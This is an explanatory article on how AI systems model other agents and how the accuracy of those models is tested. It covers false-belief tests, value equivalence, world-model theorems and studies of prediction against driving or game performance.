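# The accuracy of AI systems' models of other agents, and how it is tested

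## What is a model of another agent, and what would make it accurate?

A model of another agent is whatever a system uses to predict that agent's actions, intentions or beliefs. A poker program that expects a certain player to bluff has one, and so does a self-driving car that slows down because the cyclist ahead seems about to turn. An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them, whether a person or a program. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it has observed so far. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017), a survey of the field, represents the behaviour of an agent j as P(a_j | H), the probability that j takes action a_j after a history of observations H. It defines a model of j as a function that takes in some part of that history and returns a prediction about j, such as its next action, its current goal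 or what type of player it is.

One of the earliest methods of modelling another agent is fictitious play, which Albrecht and Stone trace to 1951. Each player counts the opponent's past moves and treats the frequencies as the opponent's strategy. Suppose the opponent in rock-paper-scissors strictly alternates rock and paper. The frequencies come out at half each, so the best reply is always paper, which wins every second round and draws the others. The player comes out ahead, but the model misses the alternation, and a player who noticed it could win every round. Much of the early work concerned games like chess, which is why many researchers still say "opponent modelling" even when the other agent is a teammate or a pedestrian.

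### Systems that learn

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward from its environment, and adjusts its policy to collect more reward over time. The reward is usually given for things like food gathered or games won, not for correct predictions about other agents. An agent trained this way will therefore form expectations about others only if they help it earn reward, or if they are a by-product of learning something else that does.

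A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, from a vast amount of text. Developers then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. To let it act, they wrap it in code that builds its prompts, runs the tools it calls for and tracks the task's progress. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this code a harness. People write a great deal about what other people think and want, and a language model can acquire expectations about people from that text without anyone designing a component for this. Researchers disagree about what its scores on psychological tests mean.

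### Explicit and implicit models

An explicit model is a separate predictor whose output goes to the part of the system that chooses actions. Petran and Edelkamp (2026), in *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, built one for a game in which two agents compete for food on an 11-by-11 grid and see only what is near them. The predictor uses the agent's recent observations to estimate, for each cell, the probability that it is the opponent's destination. The network that rates possible moves receives this heatmap as an extra input layer alongside the map of walls and food. Petran and Edelkamp train the predictor first, on simulated games between scripted players, because a network that receives noise on that layer early in training learns to ignore the layer.

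An implicit model has no separate part that predicts the opponent. The agent may still learn by trial and error that food is seldom worth walking to when the opponent is standing next to it. Its policy then contains an expectation about the opponent, though nobody can locate it there. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, an agent can either treat the others as part of the environment or estimate each one's policy and reason from the estimates. Goodman and Lucas (2020) write in *Does it matter how well I know what you're thinking?* that the first option is not quite the same as having no model. The opponent acts during training, and its actions affect the policy the agent learns.

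Albrecht and Stone point out that people can inspect an explicit model and several planners can share it, whereas implicit modelling may benefit from merging prediction with planning. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) adds that an agent with only an implicit model has no explicit mechanism for adapting, once in use, to opponents it never met in training. Explicit predictors can in theory adapt better, but inferring a whole policy from a history of moves is hard.

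The accuracy of an explicit predictor is easier to measure because it produces an answer that can be checked. With an implicit model, the investigator first has to work out what the agent expects, by studying its behaviour or the numbers inside its network.

### Actions, intentions and beliefs

*A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who walks to the fridge, opens it, looks inside and closes it again. A video would show what the person did. An onlooker would guess that the person was hungry and intended to eat, and might also guess that the person mistakenly believed there was something good in the fridge. The action, the intention and the belief are different targets of prediction, and they are checked in different ways.

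Forecasts of actions are usually easy to check, because a car that was forecast to turn left either does or doesn't. But in robot soccer, Albrecht and Stone note, a player cannot directly observe which action another robot chose and has to infer it from changes on the field.

An agent's intentions are not recorded directly. If programmers scripted the other agent, they can read its current goal from its program. Otherwise, researchers often infer the goal afterwards from what the agent did. Petran and Edelkamp work backwards through each finished game. Where the opponent ate a piece of food, they label that cell the "correct" destination for the steps leading up to it. If the opponent ate nothing more before the game ended, they use its final position instead. This method is practical, but its labels can be wrong. If an opponent heads for one piece of food, loses the race for it and turns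 to another, the method labels the second piece as its destination all along. A predictor that had correctly identified the first destination would then be marked wrong.

Beliefs are even harder to determine, except in simulation. Each forager in the same game keeps a running estimate of where the food and the other player are, and updates it on every sighting, so a researcher can print out what an agent "believes" at any step and compare that with the truth. When the other agent is a trained network that stores no such estimate, the experimenter knows only what the agent has had the chance to see. Mao and colleagues describe a grid-world test of this kind. An agent that prefers a blue object has to go to another spot first, and the experimenters move the object in the meantime. The observing system must predict whether the agent will head for the object's old location or its new one.

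Researchers cannot observe a person's beliefs directly. They can ask, but the person may misremember or prefer not to say. They can also infer beliefs from behaviour, but only by assuming something about what the person wants. In another experiment in Mao and colleagues' review, observers watch a figure walk around a campus looking for lunch and judge, from its path alone, which food truck it prefers and where it thinks the trucks are parked. A figure that walks past one truck to look round a corner may dislike that truck's food, or it may like the food but hope to find something better out of sight. Much of the supposed ground truth about human beliefs is inferred in this way, so an AI system that disagrees with it is not necessarily wrong.

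### Accuracy and effectiveness

Accuracy is how closely a model's predictions or attributions match what the other agent does, intends or believes. Effectiveness is how well the system performs its own task when it uses the model, and a model can have either without the other.

Goodman and Lucas use a simple war game in which two sides move forces between the nodes of a map. Suppose a program predicts that its opponent will attack whenever it outnumbers the defenders three to one, but the opponent actually waits for ten to one. Goodman and Lucas point out that the program will then tend to play more defensively than it should. But the error doesn't always lead to a bad move. The program might reinforce a node against a four-to-one attack that never comes, and that node might happen to be the best base for its own next advance. Conversely, a program with the correct threshold could predict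 the next attack exactly and still lose the node because it has no troops close enough to help.

Albrecht and Stone suspect that the usual notion of correctness is too strict for an agent's own purposes, and that the agent may instead need a model that is adequate, judged for instance by how well it lets the agent complete its task. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) formalizes this idea for models of an environment. Two models are value equivalent, relative to a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of functions that score states by future reward, if planning with either one changes those scores in the same way, even if the models differ in every other respect. This standard is sensible for a designer with limited memory and computing power, but less useful to someone who wants to know whether a system has understood the person it is interacting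 with.

A model of an unpredictable agent should be judged by the probabilities it assigns, because even the best possible model of someone who throws rock, paper or scissors at random predicts only one throw in three correctly. A predictor is calibrated if events to which it assigns a probability of 70 per cent happen about 70 per cent of the time. Calibration is not enough, since a forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning can be calibrated without distinguishing wet days from dry ones.

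A model can predict better than its rivals and still be inaccurate. Many systems start with several candidate models of the other agent and use Bayes' rule to shift probability towards whichever one has best predicted the observations. Albrecht and Stone warn that this gives only a relative likelihood. Suppose the candidates in the war game are attack thresholds of roughly three to one and roughly five to one, with some allowance for chance, and the true threshold is ten to one. As evidence accumulates, the program will become nearly certain that the threshold is roughly five to one, even though that is false.

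Distribution shift is a change between the situations a system was trained or tested on and those it now faces. The war game can illustrate this too. Suppose a program expects the opponent to attack once it outnumbers the defenders three to one. On a map where the opponent never has more than twice the defenders' numbers, the program will predict no attacks and be right every time. On a map where odds of five to one are common, its predictions start to fail. The model was wrong from the start, but the error could not be seen on the first map. Sometimes the other agent changes instead, because people and learning programs adapt to whoever they are dealing with.

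### The Sally-Anne test

Psychologists faced the problem of telling understanding from lucky success long before AI researchers did. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states to others and to predict behaviour from them. The term comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who called such a system of inferences a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because the system yields predictions. They showed a chimpanzee named Sarah videotapes of a man struggling with a problem, such as bananas out of reach, and then offered her two photographs, one of which showed the solution. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials. They favoured the explanation that she understood what the man wanted, but conceded that this first experiment could not rule out simpler ones, such as that she was completing a familiar sequence of events. They also set aside the question of accuracy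 as too difficult to test for the moment. By their definition, a chimpanzee would be accurate if it made its inferences on the same occasions as people do, which is a test of agreement with human judges rather than of whether the inferences about the man are correct.

Several commentators, including the philosopher Daniel Dennett, saw that correctly predicting what an agent will do proves little about whether the predictor has modeled the agent's beliefs. *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (Bloom and German, 2000) gives the example of a piece of chocolate in a basket. If I know the chocolate is there and see you looking for food, I can predict, without considering what you think, that you will go to the basket. The state of the world and your belief about it lead to different predictions only when your belief is false.

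Wimmer and Perner turned this into an experiment in 1983. Children watched a character put an object in one place and leave, then saw someone move it. They were asked where the character would look on returning. According to the abstract, which PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* reproduces, none of the three-to-four-year-olds pointed to the original place in both of the stories they heard, against 57 per cent of those aged four to six and 86 per cent of those aged six to nine. Later in the stories, the character tried either to help a friend find the object or to mislead a rival. Children who had answered the first question correctly mostly understood that a character trying to mislead the rival would send him to the object's real location.

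*Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985) simplified the task for children with autism, and its version became standard. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. The child is asked where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. The right answer is the basket. Two more questions, about where the marble is now and where it was at the beginning, check that the child has followed the story. Predicting where Sally will look requires knowing her desire as well as her belief, as Leslie (2000) observes. The story makes her desire obvious, so the test depends mainly on working out her belief. The ground truth is also known, because the storyteller decides what Sally has seen. A false-belief test is any test in which the right answer depends on what someone wrongly believes rather than on what is true.

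Bloom and German argue that we learn rather little when a child fails the false-belief task, because the child also has to follow two characters, remember two locations and understand that the question is where Sally *will* look, not where she should. Three-year-olds also fail a parallel task about an outdated photograph, which involves nobody's beliefs. Success, on their view, is informative, but it can have a simpler explanation when there are only two places to choose from. Neuroscience News' *Children Do Not Understand Concept of Others Having False Beliefs* describes a version by the psychologist William Fabricius and his team with a third, empty box. Young children then divided their answers equally between the box where the character had left his chocolate and the box that had never held any. We would expect this if they reasoned only that he did not see the move and so would get it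 wrong. With two boxes, the same reasoning gives the right answer every time. One remedy is a true-belief control, a matched story in which the character knows where the object is, so that a child who always names the first location, or always expects a mistake, answers wrongly.

Researchers can also look inside an artificial network. As a network processes an input, its units produce numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to predict some quantity from those numbers. For example, they might run a network on a thousand Sally-Anne stories, record the activations, and train a probe on half of the stories to tell whether Sally's belief is true or false. If the probe does well on the other half, the activations contain that information in a form the probe can use, but the network itself may not use it.

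## When does acting well require an accurate model of others?

A wrong expectation about another agent does harm only if it changes a decision for the worse. Suppose a self-driving car is deciding whether to turn across the path of an oncoming car. If it turns and the other driver yields, it gains 1 for the time saved. If it turns and the driver doesn't yield, it loses c for the emergency stop or collision. If it waits, it gets 0. The other driver yields with probability 0.9, but the car's software estimates the probability at 0.6.

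If p is the probability that the other driver yields, going has an average payoff of p − (1 − p)c. This is positive only when p exceeds c/(1 + c), so the car should go only if its estimate of p is above this threshold.

| c | Threshold | Best choice (p = 0.9) | The car's choice (p = 0.6) | Average cost of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | go | go | 0 |
| 2 | 0.67 | go | wait | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.83 | go | wait | 0.4 |
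| 10 | 0.91 | wait | wait | 0 |

At c = 10 the car is badly wrong about the driver but still makes the best choice. At c = 5 it waits when going would have earned 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 on average. A smaller error can also lead to a bigger loss than a larger one. An estimate of 0.95 is much closer to the truth than 0.6, but at c = 18 a car using it would enter the junction at an average loss of 0.9, which is more than the car could lose at any value of c with an estimate of 0.6.

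Observing the car at a single value of c reveals little about its estimate. If it waits at c = 10, for example, its estimate could be anything up to 0.91. Varying c reveals much more, because a car with the false estimate stops going once c reaches 1.5, whereas a car with the true one keeps going until c reaches 9. But the observer needs to know c, since a car that waits when the observer thinks c = 5 might have the right probability and a greater aversion to collisions than assumed. The same ambiguity makes it hard to infer what people want from what they do.

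### Models that are wrong but good enough

Designers of planning programs have long used this slack. *Minimal Mental Models* (Pynadath and Marsella, 2007) describes ways to reduce the number of models of other agents that a program has to consider. One method merges models that lead to the same behaviour, and another merges models that may lead to different behaviour but produce equally good outcomes for the agent doing the modelling. The paper also allows models to be merged whenever the resulting loss stays below a fixed threshold. At c = 10, a program that compares outcomes could treat 0.6 and 0.9 as the same model of the driver, but at c = 5 it could do so only if its designer accepted a loss of 0.4.

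A planner can often ignore the other agent's reasons too. *Exploiting Model Equivalences for Solving Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams* (2014) concerns planners that start with many candidate models of another agent. The planner can keep one model from each group of behaviourally equivalent ones, adjust the probabilities to match, and still reach the same solution. For example, one oncoming driver may yield because she thinks the turning car has priority, and another because he sees that the road ahead is blocked. If they yield in the same circumstances, the turning car's planner doesn't need to tell them apart.

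The value equivalence principle, which came up in the previous section, gives a general account of which errors are harmless. For a policy π and a function v that scores states, the Bellman operator computes

T_π v(s) = E[r(s, a) + γ v(s′)],

the expected immediate reward plus the score of the next state s′, discounted by a factor γ. The policy supplies the action a, and the model supplies the reward and the next state. What *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* requires of two models is that their operators give the same result for every π in a chosen set of policies Π and every v in a chosen set of functions V.

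Value equivalence is stricter than requiring the right decision. At c = 10, going is worth −0.1 with the true probability and −3.4 with the false one. Both values are negative, so the car waits either way, but the two models are not value equivalent if Π includes a policy of going. The principle allows errors that leave the scores unchanged. Suppose the driver yields by braking 70 per cent of the time and by changing lane 20 per cent of the time. A model with those two figures swapped assigns the right value to going, as long as the way the driver yields doesn't affect the turning car's score. If the car must also plan trips on which it needs the other lane, the two ways of yielding have different scores and the swapped model is no longer value equivalent.

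Adding policies or functions can only shrink the set of equivalent models. In an environment with |S| states, |A| actions and known rewards, m independent policies and k independent functions leave a set of dimension at most |S|(|S||A| − mk). When m = |A| and k = |S|, this bound is zero and only the true model remains. The same paper proves that when a model has limited capacity, the candidate that best fits the observed transitions may fail to be value equivalent even though another candidate in the same class is.

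Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, relax the requirement by asking only that the model assign the right long-run value to each policy π in a set Π (ṽ_π = v_π). Even when Π contains every possible policy, many false models can meet this condition, and planning with any of them still yields an optimal policy. Such a model may be arbitrarily wrong about anything that never affects reward, such as the background of an image. The guarantee is lost if Π omits the only optimal policy. Grimm and colleagues argue that MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play Go, chess and Atari games, in effect minimizes an upper bound on this kind of error. If they are right, MuZero's success is not evidence that its model is accurate about things that don't affect its score.

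### The good regulator theorem

The good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published in 1970, shows only that some optimal regulator of a system is a deterministic function of the system's state, as Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*. The title of Conant and Ashby's paper makes the stronger claim that anything that regulates a system well has to be a model of it, and people who think competence requires a model often cite the theorem. The function in the theorem can be trivial. At c = 10, a car that always waits is an optimal regulator of the crossing, but it contains no information about the other driver. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) make the same criticism in *General agents contain world models*, and do not accept a deterministic policy as meaningful evidence of a model. Both papers prove stronger results by requiring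 success across many tasks or situations, which an agent cannot achieve with one fixed response.

### Success when the situation changes

Regret is how much less an agent achieves than the best possible policy would. At c = 5, the car's regret is 0.4. Richens and Everitt proved that an agent with low regret across a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. Such a model predicts the effects of interventions on the environment as well as which things tend to occur together.

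Suppose most drivers flash their headlights before they yield. A self-driving car waiting to turn can do well by going whenever it detects a flash. Now suppose the headlights on a faulty batch of cars flash at random. To keep performing well after learning of the fault, the turning car must model the flash as a sign of the decision to yield, not a cause of it.

The proof shows that an agent's model can be recovered by gradually changing the environment and noting where the agent's decision switches. At the crossing with c = 5, an experimenter could replace a growing share of drivers with ones who never yield. A car with the correct estimate of 0.9 would switch from going to waiting when that share reached 7.4 per cent. A car with an estimate of 0.6 would already be waiting, so the experimenter would instead add drivers who always yield. The car would start to go when they made up 58 per cent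 of drivers.

If an agent's regret is at most δ in every shifted environment, the recovered probabilities are within a bound γ(δ) of the true ones. This bound is zero for an optimal agent and grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies whose regret grows in proportion to the model's error.

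The theorem's assumptions are demanding. The shifts include every mixture of what Richens and Everitt call local interventions, on every variable in the environment, and the agent's policy can depend on which shift has occurred. The recovered model covers only the variables that influence the agent's payoff, and the theorem excludes some finely tuned environments. The agent's decision must also not affect the environment. The crossing meets this condition only because the other driver yields with probability 0.9 whatever the car does. Richens and Everitt regard the condition as a simplification. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ceriscioli and Mohan have since extended the result to sequences of decisions that do affect the environment.

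### Reading a model off an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues keep the environment fixed and vary the goal instead. Their agent receives an instruction, such as a series of states to reach in order, and chooses actions to carry it out. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can see which one it is in. Every state is reachable from every other, and the transition probabilities never change. Suppose that on every goal with up to n sub-goals, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best policy. Its choices then determine an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with

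|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The extraction procedure consists of either-or questions. In this example, the car will meet the same driver 100 times. For each k, the observer makes the car commit, with its first action, to one of two goals: that the driver yields at most k times, or that he yields more than k times. A car that knows the true probability, about 0.9, will choose "more than k" until k is about 90 and then switch. A car with an estimate of 0.6 would switch at about 60 and fail far too often when k is between 60 and 90. The observer's estimate of P is the switching point divided by 100.

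With P = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.32 at n = 3, so an agent could satisfy the theorem's conditions and still treat the driver as yielding 60 per cent of the time. At n = 101 the bound falls to 0.045. Richens and colleagues also prove that there is no guarantee for purely immediate goals, since the choices of an agent that is optimal only for its next step give no information about the transition probabilities.

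The guarantee is also weak for rare events. Suppose a driver runs one red light in a thousand. With δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the bound permits an error of almost 0.005, so the agent may have learned a probability of zero, or one more than five times the true value.

Richens and colleagues also tried the procedure on trained agents in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which makes the theorem's bound useless. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents mastered longer goals. The researchers acknowledge that the result shows only that the policy contains this information, not that the agent uses it to plan.

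If an agent acts consistently on a false model, the same procedure recovers that false model. At the crossing, for example, the car's switch at c = 1.5 shows that its estimate is 0.6, but only its losses at higher stakes show that the estimate is wrong.

The premise of near-uniform competence is hard to satisfy. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that if an agent is less than optimal and chooses its actions from the current state alone, then for any failure rate short of total failure, there is a sufficiently long goal on which the agent fails more often than that. They propose certifying a model one transition at a time, using goals whose best achievable success depends only on that transition. For a small failure rate δ, the error is then on the order of 1/n + δ. An agent that books flights online might have an accurate model of the login page, where a mistake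 would make the booking fail, and a completely wrong model of pages it never needs. Their algorithm takes the true transition probability as an input and checks the agent against it, so it can certify an agent's knowledge only where the examiner already knows that probability.

### Chance, hidden information and memory

Several papers from 2026 drop the assumptions that the agent always makes the same choice in the same situation and sees everything relevant. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) also replaces the requirement of competence on every test goal with low regret on average. Its proofs treat predictions as bets. A single bet at even odds shows only whether the agent's estimate is above or below one half, so a car that bets on the driver yielding might estimate the probability at 0.6 or 0.9. Nayebi therefore lets the agent choose between the bet and a lottery with a known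 chance λ of winning, and varies λ. Varying c at the crossing is a special case of this method, with λ = c/(1 + c).

The share of K evenly spaced lotteries that the agent turns down in favour of the bet is an estimate of the probability. Its mean squared error is at most 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²), where δ̄ is the average regret as a fraction of the best achievable success. Suppose there are ten lotteries, with chances of 5, 15 and so on up to 95 per cent. The car with the false estimate prefers the bet to the first six, so the share is 0.6, which matches its estimate. It chooses wrongly on the lotteries at 65, 75 and 85 per cent, but its average regret over all ten is only 5 per cent.

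Good performance is much weaker evidence of an accurate model than near-perfect performance. A system can achieve 95 per cent of the best possible result, over a wide range of stakes, with a probability that is wrong by 0.3. With ten lotteries, Nayebi's bound guarantees a typical error of no more than 0.1 only if the average regret is below 0.4 per cent.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result of Richens and colleagues to agents that randomize, provided their failure rate is below one half. An agent allowed to fail half the time could answer every either-or question by tossing a coin, and its choices would reveal nothing. The theorem also holds when the agent cannot see the true state, even if all states look the same to it. Cifuentes explains that this odd result arises because the goals refer to the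 true states. An agent can therefore achieve a goal without knowing it, but must know the hidden probabilities to choose the likelier goal. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, an optimal agent would not need to know the underlying world.

When facts are hidden, acting well can also depend on memory. Yamin and colleagues consider environments that look the same at a critical point but require entirely different actions there. They prove that an agent that performs nearly optimally in all of them must have different memory contents in each at that point. If the same action suits two environments, the theorem does not imply that the agent must tell them apart.

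Yamin and colleagues built a small test called ForkWorld, in which an agent walks down a corridor to a fork and must reach either the upper or the lower end. In some episodes the up and down controls are swapped, and the agent can find out only by trying them. A network without memory succeeded 19 per cent of the time, although it could have reached 50 per cent by committing to a guess. Networks with memory of earlier steps succeeded 75 to 88 per cent of the time. The researchers then trained a probe to predict from each network's activations whether the controls were swapped. When the agent first arrived at the fork, the probe did no better than chance. On later visits, after the agent had tried one arm, the probe was right at least 97 per cent of the time for the networks with memory and 50 per cent for the network without.

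The hidden fact could be the kind of driver the car is dealing with. Suppose the car keeps meeting the same driver, who yields either nine times in ten or six times in ten. At c = 5, the car should go if the driver is the first kind and wait if the driver is the second, so the same reasoning suggests that a successful car must remember which kind it has met. At c = 1 or c = 10, it can treat both kinds alike.

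### Do the theorems cover other agents?

These theorems concern the dynamics of an environment, and Richens and colleagues describe the tasks in their proof as navigation in a single-agent environment. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) defines such models formally but leaves agents that consider other agents to future work. How far the theorems extend to other agents must therefore be inferred from their assumptions.

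The easiest case is another agent with a fixed policy that depends only on the current, visible state. Mathematically, that agent is part of the environment. If b is its action, π_j its policy and T the physical effect of both agents' actions, then

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π_j(b | s) T(s′ | s, a, b).

The theorems apply to P without modification, so an agent that achieves enough different goals must have learned how the other agent's behaviour affects what happens next. It need not have learned the other agent's policy, π_j, because two different actions by that agent may have the same result.

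It is harder to show that acting well requires an accurate model of others' beliefs than of their behaviour. A car can succeed in traffic without distinguishing two drivers who have different beliefs but behave the same way, because they produce the same transition probabilities. Richens and Everitt's theorem does seem to allow for an exception, since it covers hidden variables that influence the agent's payoff, and an oncoming driver's belief about whether the turning car has seen her could be such a variable. But the theorem would then require the car to perform well when someone changes her belief and leaves the road exactly as it is, which seldom happens in ordinary traffic. The Sally-Anne test comes close to this kind of intervention, because the marble moves while Sally's belief stays the same.

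Agents that adapt violate the assumption that transition probabilities never change. One response is to treat the other agent's changing beliefs and preferences as part of the state. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (2011) does this for planning, and lets one agent's actions change another's beliefs only through what the other observes. It shows how an agent could plan with such a model, but does not prove that a successful agent must have one. The larger state also strains the theorems' other assumptions, because no agent can see all of it and beliefs that are probabilities can take infinitely many values. Some states may also be unreachable from others, for example if a driver never again yields to a car that once cut in front of him.

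Agents that adapt to a system's behavior can make its false model of them true. At c = 5, the car with the estimate of 0.6 always waits. Suppose local drivers notice this and gradually yield to it less often, until they yield only six times in ten. The car's estimate is now accurate and waiting is its best choice at each crossing, although the drivers would have kept yielding nine times in ten to a car that went ahead.

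## Does predicting others more accurately lead to better decisions?

Researchers can measure prediction accuracy and performance separately when a system has an explicit predictor that feeds a planner, the part that chooses actions. They swap the predictor, keep the planner fixed, and compare the change in prediction error with the change in performance.

In *Not All Errors Matter*, Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) added noise to the predictions of a perfect model of a small maze. The maze had no other agents, and a program using the model had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. When the noise affected only irrelevant details, such as the position of a wandering object, the program succeeded 97 per cent of the time, as often as with the perfect model. When the noise also affected relevant details, such as the position of the key, success dropped to 37 per cent. The total prediction error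 of the two noisy models differed by only 1 per cent. The value equivalence principle would lead us to expect this result. Other agents complicate matters because they may respond to what the system does.

### A war game with the wrong opponent model

Goodman and Lucas's war game, Ground War, allows a finer comparison because its scripted opponents have known thresholds. Each side starts with 100 units on one node of a random map. In the main experiment, the opponent attacks only when it outnumbers the defenders ten to one. Goodman and Lucas gave their planners 100 different models of this opponent, combining ten thresholds for attacking with ten for retreating, and ran 2,000 games with each model.

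The experiments used two planners that simulate possible futures, with an opponent model supplying the opponent's moves. Monte Carlo tree search builds up a tree of possible moves, one simulation at a time, and returns most often to the moves that have scored best so far. The other planner, a rolling horizon evolutionary algorithm, starts with a plan of up to four actions, makes a random change, simulates the result and keeps the new plan if it scores higher. Each planner ran 50 simulations, carried out one action and then planned again. When a planner had no opponent model, the opponent made no further moves in its simulations.

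Tree search did better with any of the 100 opponent models than with no model. The evolutionary planner benefited only if the model's attack threshold was nine or ten to one. With a lower threshold, it did worse than when it assumed, also wrongly, that the opponent would stay still. Errors in the model's retreat threshold made no significant difference.

Tree search tolerated inaccurate models only within limits. All 100 models shared the opponent's basic script and differed from it only in two numbers. Scripted models were less useful in tournaments that also included other planning programs. Tree search won 51 to 52 per cent of its games with them, 53.4 per cent with no model, and 54.5 per cent when it assumed that the opponent was also using tree search. The evolutionary planner won 57 per cent with no model and at most 53.9 per cent with one.

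Goodman and Lucas suspected that a bad model hurts the evolutionary planner more than tree search because the evolutionary planner spends as much effort on the fourth action of a plan as on the first. It may choose its first move to set up a later one that works only if the opponent behaves as predicted. Tree search chooses a first move in every simulation but reaches the third move only in the last few, if at all. When the researchers shortened the evolved plans to a single action, models with thresholds from 4:1 to 8:1 no longer did significant harm, but performance still fell steeply as the model got worse. They concluded that plan length explains only part of the difference. In the maze, Wang and colleagues likewise found that errors about relevant things did more damage when the planner looked further ahead.

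### Predictions on recordings and on the road

Developers of self-driving cars usually test a predictor on recorded traffic. It receives the first few seconds of a recording and forecasts where each road user will go next. The standard score is the average displacement error (ADE), the average distance between the forecast positions and the actual ones:

ADE = (1/T) Σ_t √((x_t − x̂_t)² + (y_t − ŷ_t)²)

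Here (x_t, y_t) is the road user's actual position at step t, (x̂_t, ŷ_t) is the forecast position, and T is the number of steps. A forecast that is off by 1, 2 and 3 metres at three successive steps has an ADE of 2 metres. If a predictor outputs several possible paths, researchers often score only the one closest to the actual path.

Open-loop evaluation scores forecasts against a fixed recording. In closed-loop evaluation, a planner uses the forecasts to drive a car, and the test continues from wherever the car ends up.

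*What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (Tran, Wu and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods using eight predictors. The simplest, constant velocity, assumes everyone will keep moving at the same speed in the same direction. The most complex are neural networks that also take in the map and the movements of nearby road users. The researchers recorded nearly 60,000 scenes in a driving simulator and used most of them for training. A car then drove through 50 scenes in the same simulator using each predictor's forecasts. They ran these tests with two planners, a simple one that treats every forecast as certain and a sophisticated one that allows for uncertainty and for other people's reactions. The driving score combined speed, smoothness and how often the car came within a metre of someone else.

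Prediction error on the recorded scenes did not indicate how well the car drove with either planner. With the sophisticated planner, the car tended to drive better when predictions were less accurate, although Tran and colleagues dismiss this trend as statistically unreliable. Error measured while the predictor was guiding the car correlated much more closely with driving quality.

Tran and colleagues attribute most of this difference to what they call the dynamics gap. A car's predictions affect how it drives, and its driving affects what other road users do. At the crossing in the previous section, a car that predicts the oncoming driver will yield goes, and then has to predict what the driver will do while braking. A car that predicts the driver will continue waits, so the driver has no reason to brake. In a recording, the car that gathered the data has already gone or waited, so both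 predictors are tested on the same behavior from the driver.

The researchers estimate that the dynamics gap accounts for 77.0 per cent of the discrepancy between recorded error and driving quality with the simple planner, and 70.3 per cent with the sophisticated one. Each figure is the improvement in the correlation coefficient from switching to error measured in the simulator, divided by the total discrepancy. With the simple planner, giving predictors credit for the best of several forecasts also removed 70 per cent of the discrepancy, so the two effects must overlap. The correlations are based on only eight predictors.

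Tran and colleagues judged that even error measured in the simulator did not predict driving quality well enough with the sophisticated planner, so they looked for other causes. The most important was computing time. They ran the simulator in real time and then slowed it down to give the planner about 10 or 30 times as long for each decision.

| Predictor | Time per forecast | Driving score, real time | 10 times as long | 30 times as long |
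|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.001 s | 0.753 | 0.771 | 0.761 |
| Constant acceleration | 0.001 s | 0.739 | 0.774 | 0.779 |
| LSTM (small neural network) | 0.010 s | 0.644 | 0.753 | 0.766 |
| LaneGCN (neural network with map) | 0.024 s | 0.637 | 0.711 | 0.742 |
| HiVT (neural network with map) | 0.024 s | 0.616 | 0.730 | 0.753 |

When the sophisticated planner had to run in real time, it did better with constant-velocity predictions than with those of any neural network. The planner needs many forecasts before each decision, so a slow predictor reduces the number of possible futures it can compare. When it had 30 times as long, the small network did slightly better than constant velocity, and the other networks came close. A faster computer would presumably narrow the gap too.

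### When other road users cannot react

*Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) tested newer predictors in nuPlan, a simulator built from real driving logs. It used 50 scenes in which the car and another road user were due to reach the same spot at nearly the same time. The other road users repeated their recorded movements whatever the car did, so the dynamics gap cannot explain any mismatch between prediction accuracy and driving performance in this study.

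The researchers compared three neural networks, a smaller version of each, a crude rule that extrapolates current motion, and an "oracle" that looks up what happens next in the recording. One planner uses only the most probable path for each road user. The other, a contingency planner, prepares for several paths and delays choosing between its plans for as long as it can. nuPlan's driving score runs from 0 to 1, and a scene scores 0 if the car causes a collision.

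| Predictor | Error in the simulation (m) | Shift between forecasts | Score, single-path planner | Score, contingency planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0 | 0 | 0.746 | 0.881 |
| MTR | 0.94 | 2.61 | 0.697 | 0.818 |
| MTR-Mini | 0.98 | 2.82 | 0.697 | 0.850 |
| Wayformer | 0.87 | 3.18 | 0.654 | 0.837 |
| Wayformer-Mini | 0.88 | 2.70 | 0.693 | 0.836 |
| Autobot | 1.07 | 5.46 | 0.585 | 0.790 |
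| Autobot-Mini | 1.18 | 6.13 | 0.580 | 0.805 |
| Crude rule (one path / six paths) | 2.93 / 1.52 | 1.08 / 1.04 | 0.697 | 0.748 |

The choice of planner mattered more than the choice of predictor. The contingency planner did as well with the crude rule as the single-path planner did with perfect predictions. Even with perfect predictions, the single-path planner caused collisions in six of the 50 scenes.

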